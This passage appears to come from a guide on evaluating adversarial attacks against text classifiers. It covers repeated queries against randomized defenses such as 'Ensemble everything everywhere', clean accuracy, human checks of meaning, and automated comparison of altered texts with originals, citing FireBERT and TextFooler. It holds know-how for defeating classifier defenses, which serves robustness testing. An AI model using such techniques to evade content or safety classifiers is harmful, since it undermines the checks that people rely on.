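- **Repeated queries.** Accuracy for several numbers of repetitions, up to the point where more of them no longer help the attacker, and the total number of queries. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", this point came at about 100 random draws per gradient step. Each apparently successful text also needs several fresh classifications, to rule out a lucky draw.
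- **Accuracy on unaltered text.** A classifier that always gives the same label can't lose accuracy under attack, as one of the FireBERT combinations nearly demonstrated.
- **A check of meaning.** People should label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the originals. For entailment, they need to see the whole pair.

A separate program should also check every final text against the original. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their error with the 8/255 limit. The check would catch a similar flaw in TextFooler's sentence filter, which compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original.
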